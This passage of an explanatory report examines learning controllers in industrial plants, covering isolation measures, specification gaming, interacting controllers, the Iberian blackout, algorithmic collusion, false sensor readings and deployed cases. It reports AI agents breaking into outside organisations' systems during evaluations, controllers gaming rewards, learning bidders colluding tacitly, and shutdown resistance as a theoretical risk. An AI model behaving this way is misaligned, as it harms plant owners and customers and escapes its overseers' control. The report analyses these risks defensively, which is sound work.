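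The circuit experiment was unusually favourable to such discoveries. The transistors had no fixed roles, so almost any physical effect could influence the score. The score also rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, which Layzell had found necessary to get evolution started. Trials were also very fast, with 5 milliseconds for the circuit to settle and 2 to measure it. Ignoring other delays, the algorithm could run as many trials in about a minute as a tank controller that acts once an hour could in a year. A plant controller that sends a few setpoints to PID loops has far less freedom and gets far fewer trials.

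Bird and Layzell argue that simulation cannot reproduce this kind of discovery, because an experimenter simulates only the influences that seem relevant. A frozen policy trained in a simulator therefore cannot have learned to use a channel the simulator lacked. But engineers cannot find the channel in the simulator either, and a policy that keeps learning on the real plant can find it. Engineers can look for such channels the way the laboratory staff came across theirs, by changing things that should make no difference. For example, they have found a channel if switching off a neighbouring pump changes the controller's commands when none of its listed inputs should have changed.

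### People who widen the limits

A controller usually gains scope because its owners grant it. After a year of good results, managers ask what they are losing by keeping the limits. The controller's log supports widening them, because it records how often the best predicted command was just outside the permitted range. Google wrote in 2018 that it would expand its data-centre controller's boundaries as the technology matured, and the oil company Aramco has extended AI control in phases.

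Widening a limit is often reasonable. Luo and colleagues relaxed limits that had blocked sensible commands, and Merck let Phaidra's controllers run its cooling plants without human review after a supervised start. Both changes followed experience with the tighter limits.

Experience inside the old limits provides little evidence about what happens outside them. Suppose the town raises the tank controller's highest setpoint by 10 centimetres a year, from 8.5 metres to 8.9 after four years. With the inlet open and no demand, the water used to take 30 minutes to rise from the highest setpoint to the interlock at 9 metres, and now it takes 6. Each annual review approved a change of 10 centimetres, and together these changes removed four-fifths of the time operators have to react.

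The record that supports each change is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the tank averaged nearly one incident a year, it would have a 5 per cent chance of a three-year record without any. That figure assumes that conditions stay the same, but the proposal would change them. Operators can compare each new limit with the original safety case as well as with last year's limit, which is the same rule an update gate applies to a drifting policy.

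### What isolation can close

Isolation consists of several separate measures, and the tank is simple enough to show how each one works.

A one-way data link carries measurements out of the plant to the computer that runs the learning controller. The strictest form has an optical transmitter on the plant side and a receiver on the other, with no hardware that could send anything back. The controller still has to return its setpoint, so engineers add a separate, very narrow path. If it sends one setpoint an hour, and the setpoint can be any tenth of a metre from 5 to 8.5, there are 36 possible values, and the path carries about 5 bits an hour, or less than 16 bytes a day. That is too little to send a program in practice, but a setpoint could still overfill a tank if the allowed range is wrong.

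The PLC that receives the controller's commands checks them against a whitelist. It accepts a number in one named register, within the permitted range, no more than once an hour, and discards everything else. Any other commands the controller's software could generate therefore have no effect.

With separate credentials, the account running the controller can write that one register and do nothing else. It cannot change alarm thresholds, log in to the engineers' workstations or alter the stored measurements used to train the next policy. Engineers install new policies from a different account, and someone else holds the account that can change the whitelist.

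The last measure is to run no code that the controller supplies. A fixed program reads the policy's weights as plain numbers, multiplies them by the measurements and produces a setpoint. The computer has no command line for the policy to use and downloads nothing. The file format matters because some common formats for neural networks can also contain code that runs when a program opens the file.

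| Measure | New actuators or networks | Influence on later data and rewards | Unlisted physical channels | Limits widened by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data link | Blocks access through the data feed | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Command whitelist | Blocks every other command | Reduces it | Reduces it | No effect if the same staff can edit the list |
| Separate credentials | Blocks changes to other equipment | Protects stored rewards and records | No effect | Requires a second person's agreement |
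| No code execution | Blocks programs that could find other access | Protects the reward calculation | No effect | No effect |

Together, the four measures block access to new actuators and networks about as firmly as engineering allows, if staff configure them correctly and leave them in place. They do much less about the other columns. For example, water that flows through a permitted valve still changes next week's data, and a data diode can't stop a manager from approving a higher setpoint.

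### Bounded services and competitive pressure

Some AI researchers see bounded systems as a model for AI in general. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources, instead of one agent with long-term goals of its own. A set of such services could even improve AI. Ali and colleagues' hotel system, with its three separate learning parts, has roughly this structure. Aguirre prefers controllable tools to autonomous general agents for a similar reason.

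Bounded AI, an idea that AI-safety researchers set out in 2025, adds an explicit test. A system qualifies if people know enough about it to infer that it will not cause unacceptable damage inside or outside its domain. If they are less certain of the bound, they need stronger assurance that they can interrupt the system in time. Applying the test requires a good understanding of the domain, so a controller for a water tank qualifies much more easily than one for a chemical works. The test applies to the whole installation, not just the model, because connecting the model to more tools can extend what it can do.

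The main objection to both proposals is that competition would work against them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that systems that act on their own will outperform systems that only advise, partly because they can choose what data to gather. By the same logic, an operator whose controller also reads the events calendar, trades electricity and schedules maintenance should outcompete one whose controller only sets temperatures.

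The evidence for this pressure is weak at the level of the control loop. BCOOLER's networks learned what the commands did only after its engineers restricted their inputs, so more information had made the controller worse. The physics of a chiller also limits how much energy even a perfect controller can save. The pressure is probably stronger one level up, where a general-purpose agent could take over the engineers' work of choosing limits, approving updates and editing the whitelist, without the controller itself becoming any less bounded.

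Such agents meet most of the conditions that BCOOLER does not. They can run code, use networks and plan over long tasks, and their training text contains a lot of information about operators and computers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a disclosure by Anthropic, reported by Anadolu Agency, describe agents of this kind getting into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations in 2026. These incidents are good evidence against giving a general-purpose agent the credentials to a plant, but they provide very little evidence about a policy that turns 50 measurements into 12 numbers.

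### Which forms of scope extension have occurred

In the well-documented cases, people widened a narrow plant controller's scope, as happened in BCOOLER's trials and at Merck. BCOOLER's use of a sensor discrepancy is a borderline case of input manipulation. Its commands also shaped its later training data, as the designers intended, but nobody has shown that BCOOLER or any other plant controller raised its score by making its later task easier.

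Krueger and colleagues observed that effect in simulations, and Bird and Layzell's circuits used an unlisted physical channel. Simple optimisers with no understanding of the world produced both results, so a plant controller's simplicity does not protect against either. The agents that got into outside networks were general-purpose and had the tools to do so.

For narrow controllers, deliberate resistance to shutdown and the acquisition of new actuators remain purely theoretical, and the theory depends on conditions that engineers can prevent. The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence here than for subtler ways of extending scope, because a controller that started a pump it had no authority over would probably set off an alarm. A controller that slowly changed how the staff set their alarms might appear to be working well.

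## Harm done without leaving the permitted scope

A learning controller can stay within all four of its limits and still cause harm. Its objective may leave out something that matters, it may interact badly with other controllers, or its measurements may be false. In each case, every command can be within the permitted range, so a PLC that checks commands will pass them all. Conventional controllers and human operators can have the same problems, though not equally.

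### An objective that leaves something out

In specification gaming, a learner scores well on the objective as written by doing something its designers did not want. This can happen without any malfunction.

Suppose a water pump uses 200 euros of electricity a day under its old rules and starts four times a day. A learning controller rewarded only for saving energy runs the pump when pressure in the main is low and stops it when the pressure rises. The bill falls to 190 euros a day, but the pump now starts 12 times a day. Each start heats the motor and jolts the bearings and seals. If the pump needs a 30,000-euro overhaul after every 15,000 starts, each start costs 2 euros in wear. The pump used to need an overhaul about every ten years, and now it needs one in less than three and a half.

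| Schedule | Electricity (euros a day) | Starts a day | Electricity plus wear (euros a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 200 | 4 | 208 |
| Frequent switching | 190 | 12 | 214 |
| Moderate switching | 193 | 6 | 205 |

Frequent switching is the best of the three schedules when the reward counts only the cost of electricity. Adding 2 euros of wear for each start makes it the worst, and the controller will choose moderate switching. The engineers must get the price of wear roughly right, though, because if they set it below 50 cents a start, frequent switching is the best again.

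A minimum run time leads to the same choice without a wear term. If the pump must run for at least two hours once started and then stay off for two, it can start at most six times a day, which rules out frequent switching. A PLC can enforce this rule exactly, whereas a wear term only penalizes starts. But the rule can force the pump to keep running when the tank is nearly full, so it needs a shield that predicts far enough ahead.

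Both remedies can have side effects. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) describes a reward for heat pumps that deducts 1.33 cents for each compressor start, and more for starts close together. A controller can reduce this deduction to zero by running the compressor continuously or by never running it. If the compressor can slow down, continuous running may be what the engineers want. A separate penalty for discomfort has to stop the controller from leaving the house cold.

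Researchers have found several examples of this problem in cooling plants, mostly in simulation. Wong and colleagues wanted two simulated chillers to share the work equally, so they added a reward for balanced use. One standard learning algorithm learned to collect this reward sooner by rapidly switching the chillers on and off at the start of each run. It scored higher on the main task than the two-level design Wong and colleagues proposed, but they judged its behaviour infeasible in a real plant because rapid cycling damages chillers. In a milder case on real equipment, the ETA Factory controller constantly switched between charging and discharging its storage.

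Omitting switching from a controller's reward can lead to excessive switching in one plant but not in another. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022), a learned controller cut the weekly electricity cost from 2,214 to 2,051 dollars and switched the chillers less often than the rule-based controller did, although its reward did not include switching. In *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (2023), the learned controller also had no switching penalty, but it switched the chillers more than either of the controllers it was compared with. The engineers had added a penalty to the MPC controller only after a first version without one switched extremely often, so the omission can cause problems for conventional optimisers as well as learned policies.

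Fixing the omission can also worsen performance. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, trained a controller for a utility with six tanks and six pump and valve stations, using a simulator built from the utility's records. The controller could change its settings every 15 minutes, and its frequent large changes risked causing trouble in the network. They then made it hold each setting for two hours. In 40 test cases, this reduced the cost saving from 0.56 to 0.25 per cent and raised the number of tank-level violations from 239 to 471, still far fewer than the 1,185 under the utility's own operation. But with savings this small, a little extra wear on the pumps could easily have cost more than the controller saved.

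Engineers can add terms for wear, water levels and comfort, but they cannot know that the list is complete. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) describes a real waterworks whose storage is 10 metres deep, like the tank in the earlier examples. Its operators fill the storage before the morning or evening peak and let it fall during the day. This protects water quality by replacing old water with fresh, though it might seem wasteful to someone looking only at the electricity bill. The operators also keep at least 3 metres of water in reserve for emergencies and generally use each pump no more than once a day.

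Donâncio and colleagues designed a reward that combines all of these aims with energy efficiency and an even spread of work among the pumps. To encourage good water quality, the reward gives a bonus once the water level has fallen below 6 metres during the day. This is a proxy for fresh water, which the reward does not measure. A controller could earn the bonus by keeping the level near 6 metres and briefly dipping below it, while replacing much less of the water than the operators do. Donâncio and colleagues do not claim that their reward leads to the best policy, and suggest that a controller could instead learn from the operators' records.

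Tests cannot prove the list complete, because they measure only what somebody thought to measure. Operators are still more likely to find what is missing if they record quantities that the reward omits, such as pump starts, valve travel and pressure swings, and compare them with the same quantities under the old controller. In the invented example, a count of pump starts would reveal the problem within a day, years before the early overhaul. A change in water quality might take much longer to notice.

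A PID loop is less exposed to this problem because it does not search for cheaper ways to run the plant. A badly tuned loop can still wear out a valve, but its behaviour won't drift towards exploiting whatever the objective leaves out. Human operators also have an advantage, since many know that rapid starts ruin pumps even if no objective penalises them. But they can exploit a poor objective too, for example by postponing maintenance to meet a quarterly budget. A learning controller is riskier than either when it has a lot of freedom and few goals. The resulting harm is often gradual and expensive, but it becomes a safety problem if the fallback controller or the independent protection depends on the worn part.

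### Controllers that disturb one another

Several controllers can be stable separately and unstable together. Suppose *n* pumping stations feed the same water main, and each has a controller that measures the pressure error *e* once a minute. Each controller adjusts its own pump by enough to correct a fraction *k* of the error, as if no other station existed. The error a minute later is

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - nk)\,e_t$$

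With *k* = 0.5, one controller halves the error every minute. The table gives the result of adding more copies.

| Stations | Error after one minute, as a multiple of the last | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | The error fades |
| 2 | 0 | The error disappears at once |
| 3 | −0.5 | The pressure swings, but the error fades |
| 4 | −1 | The pressure swings indefinitely |
| 5 | −1.5 | Each swing is half as large again as the last |

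A trial with two stations would give perfect results and probably encourage the operator to install more. With five stations, an error of 0.1 bar would grow to about 0.76 bar in five minutes, even though every controller was working as designed. Engineers can prevent this by giving each controller a smaller share of the correction, or by having one controller coordinate the others, as Merck and Phaidra did when they added a fifth controller to divide the cooling load.

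Identical controllers can also fail simultaneously. Suppose a grid has 100 batteries of 5 megawatts each, and each battery's controller has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly disconnecting it on any given day. If the failures are independent, the grid loses an average of one battery a day and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing ten or more on the same day. If all 100 controllers run the same software and the same conditions trigger the fault, the average is unchanged, but the grid loses all 500 megawatts on one day in a hundred. Testing one battery more carefully would not reveal this risk, because it depends on whether the others fail at the same time.

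### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is the best recent evidence of how badly ordinary automatic controls can interact. More than 50 million people lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes an investigation by 49 experts, led by two people from unaffected grid operators.

Equipment on an alternating-current grid absorbs or produces reactive power, which does no useful work but lowers the voltage when absorbed and raises it when produced. Under Spanish rules at the time, most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. A solar plant that absorbed 20 units at full output absorbed only 10 at half output, so a fall in generation raised the voltage.

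In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid oscillated twice. According to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting ten high-voltage lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors (devices that absorb reactive power). These measures worked but also raised the voltage.

POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a trade magazine's account of the official report, describes the next stage. Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57, the high voltage triggered the protection on a transformer near Granada, which disconnected the transformer and 355 megawatts of generation. Plants near Badajoz supplying another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, followed almost at once by 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each disconnection removed equipment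 that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and an automatic scheme, built to handle power shortages, began disconnecting customers to restore the balance. POWER reports that the scheme worked as designed. But Bialek explains that those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage again and made the voltage problem worse.

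ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists as causes fixed rules for renewable plants, weak voltage support from conventional power stations, unsuitable protection settings, manually switched reactors, and a narrow margin between the normal voltage range and the level at which plants disconnect. It does not implicate any learning system. The investigators could not explain every disconnection because data were missing, especially from small generators. This leaves some uncertainty about individual devices but gives no reason to suspect a learning controller.

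The blackout is only partly a case of permitted commands causing harm. The rules required the renewable plants' fixed response, but some conventional power stations provided less voltage support than they should have, and some plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand.

Experts also disagree about the first oscillation. Bialek blames malfunctioning controls at one solar plant. In *Modern system, modern rules*, a commentary for the think tank Agora Energiewende, Kritzinger (2026) attributes the instability to electronic devices reacting to one another, which can happen even if none is faulty. She adds that the official investigation did not fully establish which devices interacted. The oscillations helped create the conditions for the blackout but did not cause it directly, so the voltage cascade is much firmer evidence of harmful interaction.

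Human operators were not a reliable safeguard either. They had connected about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity by 12:32 and had no time to connect the rest. The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the experts called for automatic voltage control that could respond faster than people.

This kind of risk would remain if learned controls replaced conventional ones, and it could become harder to analyse. Grid engineers can include a fixed rule in a simulation of the whole network, but they may not have access to the learned policies inside thousands of privately owned devices, and an update can change those policies overnight. Operators can reduce the risk by testing many copies together, releasing updates to a few sites at a time, and varying the delays before devices reconnect. People are slower and less consistent than identical software, which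 causes other problems, but they are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

### Bidding algorithms and high prices

Controllers can also affect one another through prices. The operator of a battery or power station may use software to choose its bids in an electricity market, and customers can end up paying too much even if every bid is legal.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) recount in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they did not communicate. Economists call this tacit collusion. It can last if each seller has learned that undercutting the others brings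 a brief gain, followed by a longer loss when they cut their prices too.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for the same behaviour in a simulated electricity market with four generators. Each generator observed its own output and profit and the market prices, and learned how steeply to raise its bids above cost. The study covered 18 combinations of demand, costs and grid limits. Prices were well above the competitive level when transmission lines had limited capacity, but only modestly above it otherwise.

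High prices alone do not prove collusion. If a congested line keeps out cheaper power, a local generator can charge more without cooperation from its rivals. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore chose the three most suspicious cases and forced one generator to bid for its own immediate profit. In two of them, rivals punished that generator by lowering their bids, which reduced its profit, and later raised them again. The punishment disappeared when the generators had almost no memory and gave little weight to future profits. In the third case, rivals did not punish the generator, and the researchers attributed the high prices to the grid's limits.

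Even in the two cases that looked like collusion, bids did not consistently fall when the researchers removed memory and foresight, so congestion must explain part of the high prices there too. The training method also weakens the comparison with real competitors, because the software that evaluated the generators' choices during training could use information from all of them. Rival companies would not normally share that information, even though the generators, like real competitors, bid separately. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an alarm bell and not conclusive, which seems right.

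Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied large batteries in Australia's electricity market, where two bidding systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. He recalculated market results with different bids to find what each battery could have earned. In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have lowered the profits of other batteries using the same software, even when rival companies owned those batteries.

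This happened only when one provider's software controlled more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. Eschenbaum also tested 500 artificial groups of batteries that used different providers, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did. He estimates the cost to consumers at 5.5 million dollars a year, assuming all other bids stay the same. The study suggests that regulators who count only battery owners can overestimate competition. It does not show that the software learned to hold back power, or that anyone intended it to.

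People can also collude deliberately, with or without software. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou cite experiments in which learning algorithms reached more collusive results than people did in some markets with few sellers. Fixed bidding rules cannot learn to collude, although companies that buy the same rules may still end up acting together. Collusion matters less for plant safety than an overflow or a blackout, because its direct harm is a higher bill.

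### False measurements

A controller can do harm by responding correctly to a false reading, and the problem may not show in the readings. Suppose a tank's level sensor drifts, so that its reading falls a further 5 centimetres below the true level each month. The PID loop controlling the tank keeps the reading at 7 metres. After two years the true level is 8.2 metres, but the records show a steady 7 metres and every valve command would have looked normal.

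A learning controller can worsen the effects of a sensor error because it searches for commands that appear efficient and safe. BCOOLER did this when sensor drift let it run a chiller warmer.

False readings can also enter the training data. Suppose a waterworks has two pumps that do the same job. Pump A uses 55 kilowatts and pump B uses 60, but B's meter records only 50. A controller trained on these records will choose B and waste 5 kilowatts. If engineers test the controller on other records from the same meters, it will appear to save 5 kilowatts. In data poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts the records so that the controller learns a bad rule.

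The same mechanism can defeat a safety check. If a pressure sensor reads low whenever flow is high, a model trained on its data will predict safe pressures at high flow. An ensemble's safety margin will not help much, because all its networks learned from the same readings. A human approving the new policy would see a good test score and commands within their limits.

Adversarial inputs are false readings that someone has chosen because a trained network reacts strongly to them. Each change can be small enough to look like noise. Suppose a controller has 50 inputs, and an ordinary error in any one of them moves its setpoint by 2 centimetres. Random errors partly cancel, so all 50 together would typically move the setpoint by about 14 centimetres. An attacker who made every error push in the same direction would move it by a metre. Tests with random noise can therefore make a network look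 far more robust than it is. Formal verification can help, because engineers can try to prove that no combination of small errors moves the setpoint by more than a stated amount.

The limits on a narrow controller's commands also contain some of the damage. The tank controller cannot send a setpoint above 8.5 metres, whatever reading it receives. A false level reading can still lead to an overflow if the PID loop and the protection rely on the same sensor.

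The usual defence is to install more sensors. If two level sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but their readings alone don't show which. With three, the controller can use the middle reading, which stays close to the truth if only one sensor fails. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being faulty, at least two will be faulty about once in 3,400 checks. If a tenth of each sensor's faults instead have a cause that affects all three, such as a frozen pipe or the same calibration mistake, this rises to about once in 800 checks. Buying a different type of sensor may then help more than buying another of the same type.

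Engineers can also check whether readings are physically consistent with each other. If 60 cubic metres flow into the 100-square-metre tank in an hour and 40 flow out, the level should rise by 20 centimetres. A sensor that reports no change is probably stuck. This check works well for sudden faults but poorly for slow ones. A 2 per cent error in the inflow meter alone shifts the calculated level by 1.2 centimetres an hour, more than 150 times the hourly drift in the earlier example. Adding up the flows over a month doesn't help if the meter's error is always in the same direction, because that error accumulates too. Measuring the tank's depth by hand once a month would easily reveal the drift.

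Consistency checks catch faults more reliably than attacks, because faults rarely change several readings in a way that fits the physics. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker with detailed knowledge of a power grid could falsify measurements without triggering the standard check for bad data. Network isolation makes such tampering harder. If a sensor is wired directly to the independent protection system, someone on the control network cannot alter its measurement.

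Conventional equipment and human operators can also fail in this way. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in, and the independent high-level switch also failed. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. The depot had no learning controller, and its staff were relying on the same false reading as its equipment.

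An operator may hear water running down the side of a tank or get a phone call from a neighbour, while a narrow controller receives only the inputs on its list. A learning controller is also more exposed to faulty readings than a PID loop, because it usually depends on more sensors and its training data can contain past errors. Regular rounds of the plant are therefore still worth paying for after the controller takes over, although managers may see them as one of the costs it was supposed to save.

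## What deployed systems have shown, and how much safety that demonstrates

A few learning controllers have run industrial equipment for months or years, and the companies involved report savings and smooth operation. How much this record shows about safety depends on what each controller could command, how long it ran, what would have stopped it and who counted the failures. Engineers use "deployed" both for software that moves a valve and for software that displays advice on a screen, so the word alone doesn't establish any of these facts.

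### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google gave data-centre operators a system that recommended cooling settings, which the operators vetted and applied themselves. Its developers reported a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), other researchers later criticised that claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

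Operators said the recommendations had taught them useful practices but took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a new version that, by August 2018, was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly. Every five minutes, it sent readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud. Software there chose the commands that neural networks predicted would use the least energy within its safety limits, much as BCOOLER later did. The data centre's own control system checked those commands against a second set of limits before acting on them.

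Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two screen commands, by discarding actions whose effects the software can't predict confidently and by checking the chosen action both in the cloud and at the plant. Two more are continuous monitoring for violations and constant communication between the cloud and the plant. The other four concern giving up control: an automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation, a smooth transfer without sudden changes, conventional rules to take over, and an operator's power to override the controller at any time. These four are mostly parts of one handover, so the list does not describe eight independent layers of protection. The check at the plant is probably the most valuable mechanism, because it still works if the cloud software is wrong.

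Over nine months, the reported improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 per cent to around 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more data, and their training set grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But they compared the controller with the plants' own past performance, so some of the gain could have come from weather, new equipment or changes in how staff ran the sites. The BCOOLER trials, which alternated controllers from day to day, better excluded such causes. Gamble and Gao's results also came from a version with deliberately narrow limits, which gave up some savings for safety, so they provide little evidence about the wider limits that Google planned.

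It is unclear whether this controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict and software that searches, which fits either label, and BCOOLER's developers call a similar design reinforcement learning. The term is used loosely elsewhere too. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) includes a data-centre controller, developed by Lazic and colleagues, that learned a linear model through random but safe exploration and then used model predictive control to set fan speeds and water flow.

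The controller's design matters more for safety than its name. Google's experience supports combining learned predictions with search and explicit limits, but it offers much less support for a trained network that turns measurements directly into commands. The controller's current status is hard to judge from outside. The March 2026 survey still treated the controller's basic type as unsettled, which suggests that Google has published little technical detail since.

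### A distillation column in Japan

The clearest case of long routine service comes from a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR owned the business until April 2022, when it became ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. The plant had tried and failed to automate the job with its existing controls.

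Almost all public information about the project comes from companies with an interest in it. Yokogawa, the Japanese automation firm that supplied the controller, wrote or co-wrote the announcements. The most recent account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), is a trade-magazine report of a talk at Yokogawa's user conference, produced with Yokogawa's support. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the original test.

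The controller uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) describes introducing it to the plant in stages. The algorithm first learned in a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then ran the policy on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also ran it on live data to check whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the valve settings they accepted. It began controlling the valves itself only after this review.

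At Yokkaichi, the policy set the valve positions, a job that people had been doing. This gave it more direct authority than most of the controllers described so far. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* distinguishes learning controllers that issue setpoints from those that replace the lower-level controller, and notes that they need different degrees of authority over the equipment. Fixed rules limited the Yokkaichi policy's commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the policy and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told the conference that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier."

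The controller ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeovers and no products outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. It was kept running, so the absence of takeovers reflects the staff's decisions as well as the controller's performance.

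The test resumed after a scheduled shutdown and continued for about a year, through temperature swings of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller and reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. A footnote limits the comparison to steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole plant. Manual control was also an easier standard to beat than a well-tuned automatic controller would have been. By 2026, according to Sakura, the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

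The companies' accounts differ about which model ran after the shutdown, which matters for the statistics. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after staff modified the plant during the shutdown. According to the later customer story, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both accounts may be true if the old model would also have worked, but in that case the 35-day run and the years that followed did not test a single policy. Plant staff also said they were working on a further version.

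### A gas plant, a server room and four power stations

Yokogawa's largest announced use of the same algorithm is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* dates the announcement to 29 October 2025. Several learning agents control the unit that uses a chemical called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Engineers trained the agents in a simulator, checked them, and introduced them in three phases until the agents controlled the core of the process. The existing control system supplied the safety functions.

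*Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, in Gas Processing News, reports that initial results included 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use and around 5 per cent less electricity use. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement gave no baseline or operating hours, so its figures are still weak evidence. It also called the agents "coordinated" without explaining how, which matters because controllers that are stable separately can be unstable together. Acid gas often contains poisonous hydrogen sulphide, so a failure here could be much more serious than in an office cooling plant.

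*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best academic evidence of direct control. The researchers trained a policy on historical records from a large commercial data centre, then let it set the fan speed and water valve of each unit that blows cold air into the server rooms, which means 22 commands for a room with 11 units. In about 2,000 hours of short and long experiments, they measured energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and reported no violations of safety or operating limits. The paper was peer-reviewed, though some of its authors work for a company, Global Data Solutions.

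Their policy learned about temperature limits from a penalty in its reward. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air, the penalty is proportional to

$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,T-\rho}\big)$$

where *T* is the temperature and ρ is the limit. Five degrees below the limit, this is about 0.007. At the limit it is 0.69, and five degrees above it is about 5. The penalty therefore starts to discourage warm air before the limit is reached, but the reward also counts energy. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 10 per cent slower saves 27 per cent of its power. In principle, a large enough energy saving could outweigh a small violation. That none occurred is a good result for this policy in this room, but the formula itself doesn't guarantee it.

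Zhan, Zhu and colleagues also built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit to compare their method with others, because violations are unacceptable in a production data centre. This sensibly protected customers, but it also meant that the weaker methods were never tested in production, where their results would have shown how demanding the conditions were.

A system described as "deployed" can be one that only advises human operators. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), from an earlier project led by the same researcher, describes a system deployed in four large Chinese coal-fired power stations to improve combustion. At one station, it read more than 700 sensors and recommended values for more than 70 controls. A red or yellow number on the screen marked a setting that was far from the recommended value, and the operator decided whether to change it.

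The published tests of DeepThermal lasted between about one and two hours. In one, efficiency rose from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent. A gain of half a per cent can save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year at a 600-megawatt unit. But each station's performance was compared only with its performance an hour earlier, and the published gains were the largest recorded, so they may reflect favourable conditions. The tests also provide very little evidence of what the policy would do alone, because the published results don't show how often operators ignored its recommendations.

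| Site | Controller's authority | Main safeguards | Reported duration | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Directly controlled cooling | Two checks on commands, handover to rules, operator override | Nine months, to July 2018 | Efficiency gain rising from 12% to about 30% | Google and DeepMind |
| ENEOS column | Moves two valves | Fixed limits, alarms, interlocks, return to conventional control | 35 days, then more than four years of use | 40% less steam than under manual control | ENEOS and Yokogawa |
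| Fadhili gas plant | Several agents control acid gas removal | Safety functions of the existing plant | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Aramco and Yokogawa |
| Commercial data centre | Set fans and valves of cooling units | Temperature penalties in training | About 2,000 hours in several experiments | 14–21% less cooling energy | Researchers, some from industry |
| Four coal-fired stations | Recommended combustion settings | Operators made every change | Published tests of about one to two hours | Efficiency up by at most 0.3 to 0.65 points | The system's developers |

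Only the ENEOS column has a public record of years of routine service. Google's controller had gone beyond a pilot by 2018, but the published results cover only its first months. Fadhili is in operation and under evaluation, the commercial data centre hosted experiments, and the power stations used the software for advice. The Merck cooling plants described earlier fall between Google and ENEOS, with supervised trials followed by long periods of direct control.

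### Grids, water and wind

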